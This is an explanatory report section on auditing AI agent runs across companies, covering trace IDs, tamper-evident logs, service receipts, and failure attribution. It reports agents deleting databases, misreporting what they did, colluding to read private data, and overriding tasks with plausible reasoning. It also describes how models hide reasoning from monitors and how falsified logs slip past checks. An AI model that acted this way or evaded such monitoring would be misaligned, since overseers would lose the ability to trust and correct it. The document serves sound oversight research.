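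Chocron and colleagues would keep the agent anonymous until somebody reports harm. Operators would not have to register or disclose their identity to sites. The vendor would search its logs only for an authorised party, and would not show that party unrelated sessions. However, the vendor could still identify users, and it would have to keep the text of everyone's sessions for a while to find the few relevant ones. A government authorised to request searches could also use them to find a critic, so the rules on who may make requests matter as much as the technology.

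The most practical approach is to base identity requirements on what the agent is trying to do. Shops already let people browse without a name and ask for one at the checkout. Websites could similarly require no identity to read a public page, a signed request for heavy traffic, and a delegated token or mandate to enter an account or spend money. This would cover the cases of the kettle and the boots without affecting the person reading about an illness. It would do little about an agent that publishes an attack on somebody from a free account, since a site that allows anonymous posts from people can't easily demand names from agents it doesn't recognise.

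## How is an agent's run recorded across several systems?

A service can use a token or signature to identify whose agent is making a request, but its log still covers only part of the run. Suppose Maria, the employee in the token example, asks her company's office agent to send a customer a replacement part. The agent looks up the address and passes the delivery to a courier firm's booking agent, which books a van. The parcel goes to 14 Mill Lane, but the customer lives at 41 Mill Lane. To find out where the digits were swapped, someone has to combine the two companies' logs.

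### Joining two companies' logs

Matching the logs by time would be unreliable, because the office agent might hand over forty deliveries in a minute and the companies' clocks might disagree. A better way is to give the run an identifier that travels with each request. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the body that sets many of the web's technical rules, defines a line of text for this purpose:

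```
traceparent: 00-7c1e0b52a94d4f6e8d3a61f0c2b59e74-3f9a1c7be2046d58-01
```

The first two digits give the version of the format. The 32 characters after them are the trace ID, which stays the same for the whole run. The next 16 identify the step that sent the request, which becomes the parent of the step that receives it. The final 01 means the sender may have recorded its own step.

Maria's company creates the trace ID when the run starts. The courier's software keeps that ID, gives its own step a new one, and notes the sender's step as the parent. With shortened step IDs, the joined logs look like this:

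| Step | Whose log | Step ID | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out Maria's request | Her company | a1 | None |
| Look up the address | Her company | a2 | a1 |
| Hand over the delivery | Her company | a3 | a1 |
| Accept the delivery | Courier | b1 | a3 |
| Book the van | Courier | b2 | b1 |

An investigator with both logs can start at the van and follow the parents back to Maria. But the trace ID doesn't give either company access to the other's log, so they still have to agree to share their logs.

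The parent links show which step called which, but not where the data came from. The lookup and the handover have the same parent, so the table can't show whether the office agent took the address from the customer's file or from Maria's message. Nian and colleagues note that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. The investigator therefore has to compare the addresses, if the logs contain them.

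The link between the logs is also easy to lose. W3C requires software that receives the line to pass it on, but a tool that ignores the standard can drop it. Many monitoring systems also save money by recording only a sample of requests, perhaps one in a hundred. Sampling works well for finding out why software is slow, but poorly for investigating one lost parcel. When the sender's line includes 01, W3C recommends that the courier record its side too, but doesn't require it. Because nobody signs the line, any program can copy or invent a trace ID, so a matching ID doesn't prove that two steps belong together.

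### What OpenTelemetry records by default

Trace Context doesn't specify what to write down about each step. Many companies use the formats of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sort the fields for invoking an agent into levels:

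| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Always required | Name of the operation, provider of the model |
| Required where available or applicable | Agent's name, ID and version; conversation ID; model requested; type of error |
| Recommended | Model that answered, response ID, amount of text in and out |
| Off unless somebody turns it on | Messages given to the model |

The list of tools available to the agent is also off by default, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

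With these defaults, the log at Maria's company could show that the office agent called the courier's agent at 14:03, but not which address it gave. That is enough for an engineer who wants to know how long the call took or what it cost. None of the required or recommended fields records who the agent is acting for or whether anyone approved the action. A company can add such fields, but another company's software may not recognise them.

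The conventions are also changing. A copy of the agent conventions from 30 April 2026 was still marked "Development", and OpenTelemetry had by then split the span for invoking an agent into two, one for remote agents and one for agents inside the same program. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry tells existing tools to keep using the older names by default. Maria's company and the courier could therefore both use OpenTelemetry but store the same fact under different names, so an investigator should search for both names.

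### Where should the recorder be?

The harness usually writes the record, but a company can also record the agent's requests at a gateway. This is a separate program that the agent can't alter and that its requests must pass through to reach outside services. The service that receives a request can keep a record too.

| Recorder | What it can capture | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Maria's instruction, the text given to the model, every tool call | Entries that a bug or intruder removes, and what a script does once the agent has started it |
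| Gateway | Each request that passes through, the rule applied to it, and refused attempts | Requests that take another route, and the instruction behind a request unless the harness sends it |
| Courier's service | The request as it arrived and what the courier did with it | Attempts that Maria's company blocked, and the office agent's other steps |

A gateway is most useful when the agent can run commands on the same machine as its harness, because such an agent might be able to edit the harness's log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with five trust levels. It lets agents write their own records at the lowest two levels and recommends an independent recorder for the other three. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to leave anything out. That is true of the program, but the company that owns it may have a strong incentive to do so, even if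 the program is independent of the agent.

The courier's log is more useful in a dispute because Maria's company can't edit it. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) bases its whole design on this idea. The user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own side, and the service records the request it received instead of relying on the agent's description. The paper acknowledges that the design fails if the service refuses to keep a record or if everyone involved colludes.

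A gateway also has to be hard to bypass. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) warns that its recorder misses any action that bypasses it, and that the log won't show the gap. A simple precaution is to give the courier's access key only to the gateway, so that a request sent by another route fails.

A log entry written after an action can't prove that anyone checked the action first. For systems that are high-risk under the EU AI Act, Sharif's format requires a record before the agent sends a message, changes a database or moves money, and expects another afterwards. If the first record had no matching second one after a crash, an investigator would know that the action may have happened and could ask the courier.

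### A hash chain with three records

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same digest.

In a hash chain, each record contains the digest of the record before it. Sharif's format calculates it like this, where r(n) is the nth record, H is SHA-256 and p(n) is the digest stored in record n:

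p(n) = H(r(n − 1))

The software first puts the record into a standard layout, so that a stray space doesn't change the result. Here is the log of Maria's company, with invented four-character digests instead of real ones, which have 64:

| Record | Content | Stored digest of previous record | Record's own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read customer's address: 41 Mill Lane | None | 9c4e |
| 2 | Asked courier to deliver to 14 Mill Lane | 9c4e | b71a |
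| 3 | Courier confirmed the booking | b71a | 20d8 |

The office agent made the mistake. Someone at the company wants to blame the courier, so he changes "14" to "41" in record 2. An auditor then recalculates the digests:

- Record 1 still gives 9c4e, which matches the value stored in record 2, so this check passes.
- Record 2 now gives e35f, but record 3 still contains b71a, so this check fails.

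The auditor now knows that the two records no longer fit together, but can't recover the original address from the digest.

A more careful forger would also replace b71a with e35f in record 3. Nothing comes after record 3, so every check would pass. In a log with a thousand later records, the forger would have to recalculate the hashes in all of them, which takes a computer almost no time. A hash chain therefore protects a log only from someone who can't rewrite everything after the change.

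The end of the chain is weak for the same reason. In a test of another logging design, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the checks missed entries deleted from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Sharif's format recommends a closing record with the number of records and a digest of the whole session. This closing record helps if someone keeps a copy where the forger can't reach it.

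### Signatures and outside timestamps

If the recorder also signs each record with a private key, an intruder who has access to the log but not the key can't produce a valid signature for the altered record 2 or the rebuilt record 3. Maria's company holds the key, so it could still change the address, rebuild the chain and sign everything again.

An outside timestamp makes it much harder for the company to rewrite its log unnoticed. At 14:05, the company sends the digest of record 3 to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs both and sends them back. The authority never sees the records themselves. Each digest depends on the one before it, so if the company rewrites record 2 the next day, record 3's digest changes and no longer matches the signed one. A single timestamp therefore protects all the earlier records too. But the company could still have rewritten the log before 14:05,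 so the protection depends on how often it gets a timestamp.

A dishonest company could also prepare two versions of the log, get both timestamped, and later produce whichever suited it. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this a fork. They deal with it by publishing a digest of each batch of records on a public blockchain. Everyone can see the same list there, and the first digest for each batch counts. With 100 records in a batch, they estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 records on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network.

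They accept that companies which already trust the same auditor or timestamping authority may find it cheaper and simpler to use that. More simply still, Maria's company and the courier could send each other their latest digest at every handover. Each would then hold evidence the other couldn't alter, though the digests wouldn't prove that a record was true when it was made.

### Three internet drafts

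Sharif's format and the architecture by Kuehlewind and Birkholz are both internet drafts, documents that people submit to the IETF for discussion. A third draft, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), defines a portable transcript of an agent's session.

| | Agent Audit Trail | Auditing architecture | Conversation records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal | One log format that reveals tampering | Linking records held by different parties | A transcript that works across vendors and that others can verify |
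| What it records | Actions, decisions, handovers, errors | Conversations, actions, delegations, changes in permission | Messages, tool calls, results, reasoning, system events |
| Main fields | Twelve required, including agent, session, time, outcome and previous digest | Examples only: trace ID, parent, agent, person it acts for, permissions | Required: session, model, its provider and the entries |
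| Text of tool calls | Digest only | Digest preferred | Full input and output |
| Signature | Optional | Optional | Optional |

Agent Audit Trail forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, so in the delivery example, its record of the handover would contain only a digest of the message. An auditor would have to get the message from a separate store and use the digest to check that nobody had changed it. A conversation record would contain "14 Mill Lane" in full, but it may omit the time of each entry and the ID that links a tool call to its result, since these are optional.

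Of the three, the architecture best records the authority behind an action. Its sample record of an action includes the agent, the person it acts for and the agent's permissions at the time, and a separate type of record shows when those permissions changed. If Maria had to approve the delivery, her approval would appear there. None of the twelve required fields in Agent Audit Trail identifies the person who gave the instruction. But the architecture's field names are placeholders, so developers can't yet use them to build compatible software.

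The architecture and the transcript could be used together. Birkholz helped write both, and the architecture names the transcript as its main candidate for recording conversations between users and agents. The transcript draft's seven goals include helping operators spot unauthorised tool calls and gaps between an agent's reasoning and its actions.

None of these drafts is an IETF standard. An internet draft is valid for at most six months unless a new version replaces it, and publishing one doesn't mean the IETF supports it. Sharif's draft is labelled as intended for the standards track, but the IETF's status page for its first version lists it as an individual draft with no intended status. Its current version is valid until 19 February 2027. The first version of the transcript draft expired on 29 August 2026, and the first version of the architecture draft expired on 19 November.

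Companies should also check Sharif's claims about compliance. The version of 19 August 2026 still gives 2 August 2026 as the date the EU AI Act's logging rules take effect, although the EU had already postponed them. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging, as a standard on the AI system life cycle.

### How much does recording slow an agent down?

Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, their tool for checking each tool call before it runs. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay exceeded 23.1 milliseconds for 1% of calls. The measured time includes extracting the call's text, sending it to the checking service, classifying it and applying the company's rules. Aegis also signs and chains its records. Nian and colleagues report 8.3 milliseconds for checking and recording together, but their list of timed steps doesn't mention signing.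 A model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so few users would notice the delay.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured recording on its own. They simulated an agent that made 10,000 tool calls, repeated the test 30 times on one computer, and added protections in stages. To test the protections, they tampered with ten different places in a log:

| Kind of log | Median time per record | Storage per record | Edits caught | Forks caught |
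|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Detailed fields and a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| With a combined digest for every 100 records | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| With that digest on a blockchain | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The full system took about 27 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second) and 240 bytes more per record than a plain log. Its totals were 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, which the paper's summary mistakenly gives as the amounts it "adds". The one edit that the hash chain missed was to the last record, as the three-record example would suggest. Deletions gave the same results as edits. The simulated forgers apparently didn't rebuild the later links, so the chain's score of 9 out of 10 is probably higher than it would be against a careful forger.

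About one record in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder was preparing a digest for the blockchain, which a working system could do in the background. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real runs by a coding agent. The full system added about 14 microseconds per record, but those runs contained only 38 events.

Tests like this mostly measure the cryptography, but saving the record safely can take much longer. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), writing an audit record took 39 to 56 microseconds in a laboratory version that kept it in memory. In a real product that wrote to a database, the median over only 20 writes was 6.34 milliseconds. That is more than a hundred times as long, but still short compared with the time a model takes to respond.

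Some checks take far longer than recording what an agent did. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports about 0.1 milliseconds to sign something and less than 0.015 milliseconds to extend a hash chain, but 150 to 500 milliseconds to have another language model check a prompt for safety. A company worried about speed should look at those checks before it cuts its logs. Performance in large systems is less certain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports about 0.17 milliseconds for all its checks on a request with one tool call, but that test ran on one laptop and did not cover thousands of agents.

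### Is it better to block bad actions?

A trace of the delivery might settle who pays for the lost part, but checking the address against the customer's file would have prevented the loss. Checks would also have prevented the database deletions at PocketOS and Replit. A company with a limited budget might reasonably spend it on blocking bad actions instead of recording them.

Nian and colleagues argue that the same checkpoint can block calls and record them, because it already has most of the information the record needs. Aegis receives the tool's name and arguments, applies the rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person. Saving that decision takes little extra work. In *Proof of Execution* (2026), the decision took 1.1 milliseconds and sealing the record took 0.8, out of a total of about 2.7.

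A company also needs records to find out which calls were blocked by mistake. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks that the researchers had prepared, but it also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Real attackers will try attacks beyond those 48, and if one gets through, the company needs a record of it to write a better rule.

Some harmful behaviour is also hard to recognise from a single call. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* describes agents that collude so that one request reads private data from two offices. ATI's blocking checks mostly let this collusion through, but its log flagged it.

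Combining the two jobs has a weakness, because the designer must choose what happens when the log stops working. If the agent has to wait for each record, a full disk could stop every delivery. *Authenticated Workflows* avoids the wait by writing its log in the background, but a crash could then lose the most recent records, probably the ones an investigator would want most. A sensible compromise is to make the agent wait for the record before payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and to log its searches in the background.

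### Who keeps the trail together?

An agent's developer has to build a harness that can save inputs, tool calls and results, and ideally gives users a way to see what the agent did for them. The operator decides how much to log for its own use of the agent, protects the logs and responds to alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the orchestration software that divides the work among them is best placed to keep their records linked.

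That arrangement works inside one company. In the delivery example, nobody runs the orchestration for both agents, so nobody is responsible for keeping the trace ID intact between them. The two companies would have to cover this in their contract, which should require them to pass on the trace ID, record every handover instead of a sample, keep the address, and provide the matching records within a set time if a parcel goes missing.

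They should also test the arrangement after each software update by sending a dummy parcel and trying to trace it. If an update to the courier's system drops the trace ID, deliveries will continue as normal, and neither company may notice until a customer complains.

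## Can the record of an agent's run be believed?

A dummy parcel can show that two companies' logs still join up, but not that the entries in them are true. Suppose the log at Maria's company has the office agent asking the courier to deliver to 41 Mill Lane, while the courier's log has 14. The company's entry could be wrong in three ways:

| What went wrong | Example | Does a seal detect it? |
|---|---|---|
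| Somebody changed the record later | The harness logged "14", and an employee changed it to "41" | Yes, unless he could also rebuild the seal |
| The record was false from the start | The agent sent "14", and the harness logged "41" | No |
| The harness left something out | The agent sent two requests, and the harness logged only the one with "41" | No |

A seal here means any protection that the writer adds to its own record, such as a hash chain or a signature. It protects whatever the harness wrote, true or false.

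### Sealing a false record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with aider, an open-source coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Another harness, SWE-agent, left events out of its records without any interference from the researchers. It accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the record lacked tool calls that the model had made.

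SWE-agent never carried out those calls, so the gaps didn't hide any deletion or email. The gaps still matter because an auditor needs to know about refused attempts too. Most harnesses in the study did better. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

Dai and colleagues also audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other thirteen lacked even that. These judgements came from a language model. A model from a second vendor gave the same result for fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and also passed none of them. Human annotators checked other parts of the audit but not this one.

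### Can a careful reader spot the problem?

To find out, the researchers ran five coding harnesses on fourteen short tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real software, and six came from a standard collection of bugs. Three language models from different vendors and a panel of volunteers read the records. Each reader also got the failing test result from before the run and the code changes at the end, neither of which the harness had written.

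When given the records, the models correctly named the software fault that the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the finished code. The human panel got 11 of the 14 tasks right.

The readers were much worse at noticing alterations. The researchers copied 115 records and changed one item in each copy, for instance by turning a failed test into a passed one.

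| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged 85% of the altered records, but it also flagged many clean ones. If somebody had altered 10 records out of 100, Gemini would flag eight or nine of them along with about 38 clean ones. Claude would flag about five clean records but would miss half of the altered ones.

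Omissions were even harder to detect. Claude judged 7 of the 14 incomplete aider records unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged more of the honest records than of the incomplete ones.

Claude caught all 14 invented sentences when the researchers asked whether a record was faithful, but when they asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. An auditor who uses a model to read logs should therefore ask it whether the log is faithful, though this apparently won't reveal what the log leaves out.

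All three models also overrated their evidence. The share of citations they labelled as resting on something besides the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the true share. This is a concern for investigations like the one at OpenAI, where outside reviewers relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts.

### Comparing two accounts

A reader with only one account of a run has nothing to check it against, so Dai and colleagues set up a second recorder that kept its own ledger outside the harness. It logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process that started on the machine, and every file that changed. Simple software then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Text found only in the ledger was an omission from the record, and text found only in the record was an invention or a change.

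In the most convincing test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs began. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It reported missing entries in 15 of those 84, but these were real gaps that SWE-agent had left.

An earlier test had caught 109 of 115 alterations, but its false-alarm rate is hard to interpret. With only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, 37 of 115 clean records triggered an alarm. The number fell to one after they added more exceptions, some of which they wrote after reading the records.

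They also tried to defeat the method. A model that knew the rules failed in all 65 attempts to get newly written text past the comparison, but succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the same record. A one-line fix stopped 50 further attempts, though it caused false alarms on 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

In the hardest case, the harness also falsified what the model saw, changing a failed test result to a pass before passing it on. The ledger of model traffic therefore contained the false result too. But the second writer had separately logged the test process's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

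The method has limits:

- The operator runs the ledger and could rewrite it. The best protection is a copy that the operator doesn't control. The model vendor's stored copies of 708 calls matched the ledger exactly, but not every vendor keeps such copies.
- The last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger has only the code with which the process ended.
- The comparison doesn't cover the prompts that the harness itself writes.
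- The study covered five coding harnesses, one operator, and tasks of at most seven minutes.

The office agent's work also differs from these tasks because its most important effects happen on the courier's computers, where the company's second writer can't observe them.

### Receipts from the service

The courier can record what reached it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that every service an agent calls should sign a receipt. The proposed protocol, Sello, would handle the delivery like this:

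1. The office agent shows the courier a signed access token, which contains an encryption key belonging to Maria's company.
2. The courier books the van or refuses. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, and digests of the request and the response.
3. The courier encrypts the receipt so that only Maria's company can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a public append-only log.
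4. The company searches the log for receipts linked to its token, checks the courier's signature and decrypts them.

The agent can't forge such a receipt because it doesn't have the courier's signing key. The agent's operator doesn't have the key either, which matters if Maria's company pays another firm to run the agent. The receipt doesn't contain the address, but Maria's company can calculate the digest of the request it believes the agent sent and compare it with the one in the receipt. If the company's log has 41 and the digests differ, its account of the request conflicts with the courier's.

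The receipt might not settle who is right. Figuera treats the service as an independent witness, but the courier has an interest in the dispute and could sign a false receipt. Still, it would have to do so at booking, before it knew anybody would complain.

Valid receipts also don't prove that none are missing. If the log holds twenty receipts for the company's token and the log's operator returns ten, all ten will pass every check, because the checks only show that each receipt is in the log. Receipts could also be missing because the search index is incomplete or the company searched the wrong log.

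Figuera suggests some remedies. The log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, the company could download the whole log, or services could publish to several logs at once. But these remedies help only if a receipt exists. If the agent used a service that issues none, the company would find nothing and couldn't tell whether the agent had been idle or had acted elsewhere.

That is normal at present. Figuera says that no services have joined as of 2026 and admits that they have no inherent reason to.

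### Receipts from the harness

Issuing receipts from the harness itself is much easier, since no other company has to agree. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a harness that signs a receipt for each tool call with a key that the model never receives. The harness then compares the model's statements with the receipts and flags any mismatch, such as when an email search returned three messages and the model reports five.

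In a benchmark of 1,800 constructed examples, the method caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts. It also flags statements that no tool result supports, so it might have helped the Replit user whose agent wrongly told him he couldn't restore his database.

Basu's receipts protect a user from the model's mistakes, but not from whoever controls the harness and its key. They are therefore seals in the sense used above, and would be of little use to the courier in a dispute.

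### Does written reasoning explain an action?

Even an accurate and complete log of requests may not show why the agent sent the wrong address. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and the harness can save it. The office agent might have written that it was taking the address from Maria's message. An investigator can compare the address with the message, but will find it harder to establish that the written reason led to the action.

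Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) is an early study of how a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. Researchers usually test for such omissions by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases without a planted hint. In one, the prompt contradicted the idea that Wilson was neutral and trying to keep the United States out of a war. In 27 of 30 attempts, the model's reasoning didn't mention how it would portray him. In the other three, it treated his neutrality as fact and didn't mention the prompt.

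An agent's reasoning can also look responsible while the agent departs from its task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would faithfully convey what a source contained. In one set of tests, about 65% of a Claude Sonnet model's reasoning chains justified overriding the task, typically by arguing that the source was misinformation. A reader who saw only the reasoning might approve of this caution. Readers need the original instruction to see the departure, which is another reason to keep it in the record.

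The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, expects written reasoning to be less helpful than before. In AISI's December technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. The accompanying article, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes oversight as a way to understand incidents afterwards as well as to stop them.

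凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten work could presumably also make a fairly complicated decision that leaves no trace in its written reasoning.

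The second result is that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

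AISI's test of control used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models hide things in ordinary use. Buyers can't easily find out either. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests of whether its models' written reasoning reflects their actual reasoning.

Investigators should still keep and read an agent's reasoning, but they can put more weight on what it contains than on what it lacks. If an agent writes that it plans to fool a scorer and its next tool calls do that, the two support each other. The absence of a bad motive in the reasoning is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

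### Does a true record reveal the cause?

Even when everyone accepts the log, an investigator still has to work out which step caused the failure, and in a long run with several agents, that can take an expert hours. Researchers have been trying to automate this job, which they call failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as finding the earliest step whose error ultimately made the run fail. Two measures of a method's performance are agent accuracy, the share of failures for which it names the right agent, and step accuracy, the share for which it finds the exact step. Finding the step is harder because one agent may act dozens of times.

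The first benchmark for tracing a failure to the agent and step that caused it, Who&When, appeared in 2025 and contains 184 failed runs. The best methods at the time identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

Part of the difficulty lay in the logs, which contained what each agent had produced but not what it had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the cases. They built a new benchmark from 220 failed runs with full traces, including every agent's inputs, and compared how well a method did with different amounts of information:

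| What the method could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace, and the ability to rerun parts of it | 67% | 33% |
| The same, without knowing the task's correct answer | 61% | 28% |

Keeping the inputs helped far more than being able to rerun the agents. For the lost parcel, this means saving the file and the message that the office agent read, as well as the request it sent. The investigator also happens to know the correct address, 41 Mill Lane.

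Part of the remaining error may arise because people can disagree about which step was decisive. Experts who labelled the runs independently reached only moderate to substantial agreement on this. Chen and colleagues also don't always blame the first mistake. If Maria's company had a checking agent to compare addresses, and it missed the swapped digits, their rules would make the checker's step decisive, because the company could still have corrected the address until then. Another investigator might reasonably blame the office agent.

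Later methods have done better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that first filters out steps unlikely to matter, then identifies the responsible agent 72.3% of the time and the responsible step 50.0% of the time. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy in its own comparison on Who&When, but finds that every method is still markedly worse at identifying steps than agents. These papers use different models, and not always the same runs, so their scores can't be properly ranked, but even the method with the highest step score picks the wrong step half the time.

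All these methods look for a single cause, but some failures have more than one. Suppose the office agent sends "14", and the courier's system would have replaced any address with an outdated "14" from its own files. Correcting only one of these mistakes would still send the parcel to the wrong house.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, give each party a degree of responsibility instead:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

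X is a smallest set of messages that would have to be different to prevent the harm, and W is the set of other messages that would have to stay the same for that change to prevent it. In the parcel case, X contains both mistakes and W is empty, so each party's degree is 1/2. The degrees needn't add up to one, because they aren't shares.

Du and Chen's system, Audita, has every agent sign its messages and cite the earlier messages it acted on. It then reruns the incident without each suspected cause to see whether the harm still occurs. In teams of models solving school maths problems, its error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model asked to judge. That comparison is biased towards Audita, because Du and Chen calculated the "true" responsibility with the same theory Audita uses.

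A simpler and more persuasive test used 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault. Audita found no one at fault in any of them, but the language models named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. A model asked to find the guilty agent in a log may therefore name one even when no agent is at fault.

Most of Audita's advantage depends on rerunning the incident. On Who&When, whose logged runs can't be repeated, a reduced version identified the responsible agent 40.8% of the time and the faulty step 32.1% of the time, about the same as asking a language model. Exact reruns also require fixed model weights and fully repeatable software, which a company using a vendor's hosted model usually doesn't have. All the evidence comes from simulations and test problems, not from real accidents or working business systems.

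Who is to blame depends on rules as well as facts. When Du and Chen kept the causes of incidents the same but changed each party's duties, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. Maria's company and the courier could agree on every entry in both logs and still disagree about whose job it was to check the address.

### What if the log is gone?

A company that has lost its harness's log should first ask the model vendor and the services the agent used for their copies. If those are gone too, it may still have text the agent produced, such as a report or an email.

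Nian and colleagues describe a method for working out which agent wrote which part of a text that several agents wrote. While each agent writes, the software slightly shifts the agent's word choices in a pattern that depends on that agent's secret key. An auditor with the keys later scores each stretch of the text against the patterns and marks the places where the best match changes.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of the text's tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. It also recovered most of the order of the agents' passages. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. Guessing among four to six agents would be right about as often, but rival methods scored only 0% to 4.2%, so the measure may be stricter than a simple count of right guesses.

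The company has to build in the patterns before the agents write anything, so the method can't help with an investigation that nobody planned for. It also identifies only which agent wrote a text. It might show that a drafting sub-agent wrote a long message to the courier, but not whether anyone approved the message or whether the sub-agent had read the customer's file. An address like "14 Mill Lane" is probably too short to carry a detectable pattern.

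## What do the records cost, and how do they conflict with privacy?

A company that kept every word its agents read and wrote would rarely have to rely on partial records. The cost of storage is a weak reason not to keep everything. Reading the records costs far more than storing them, and data protection law limits how much the company may keep.

### Storing a year of runs

Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 runs a day, and the company keeps the records for a year. Each run has 50 model calls. The first call contains 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and each round adds another 2,000. English text takes about four bytes per token.

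Saving the full input of every call is wasteful, because each call repeats everything before it. The 50 inputs add up to:

50 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 2,950,000 tokens

That is 11.8 MB per run. Without the repeats, the run contains 10,000 + 50 × 2,000 = 110,000 tokens, or 0.44 MB. A log of digests and references might need two records per round. At 512 bytes per record, the size Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for their full system, the log would take about 0.05 MB.

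| What the harness saves | Per run | Per day | Per year | Monthly cost of a year's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input of every call | 11.8 MB | 118 GB | 43 TB | $990 |
| Each piece of text once | 0.44 MB | 4.4 GB | 1.6 TB | $37 |
| Digests and references only | 0.05 MB | 0.5 GB | 0.19 TB | $4 |

The last column assumes that ordinary cloud storage costs $23 per terabyte per month. Even the largest figure is small compared with the cost of running the agents. At 50 cents per million tokens, one day's model calls would cost $14,750, more than a year of the most expensive storage.

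Making logs searchable can raise the bill, because services that do this often charge for each gigabyte they take in. At $0.50 per gigabyte, the largest log would cost about $21,500 a year. Screenshots, which agents that work through a browser may take, can also add to the cost. Fifty screenshots of half a megabyte each would add 25 MB to every run, or 91 TB a year, so a company with such agents should decide how to handle images before text.

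The option in the middle row looks like the best choice for most companies. If the harness also lists which pieces of text each call contained, and keeps any summary that replaced older text, an investigator can rebuild every input exactly.

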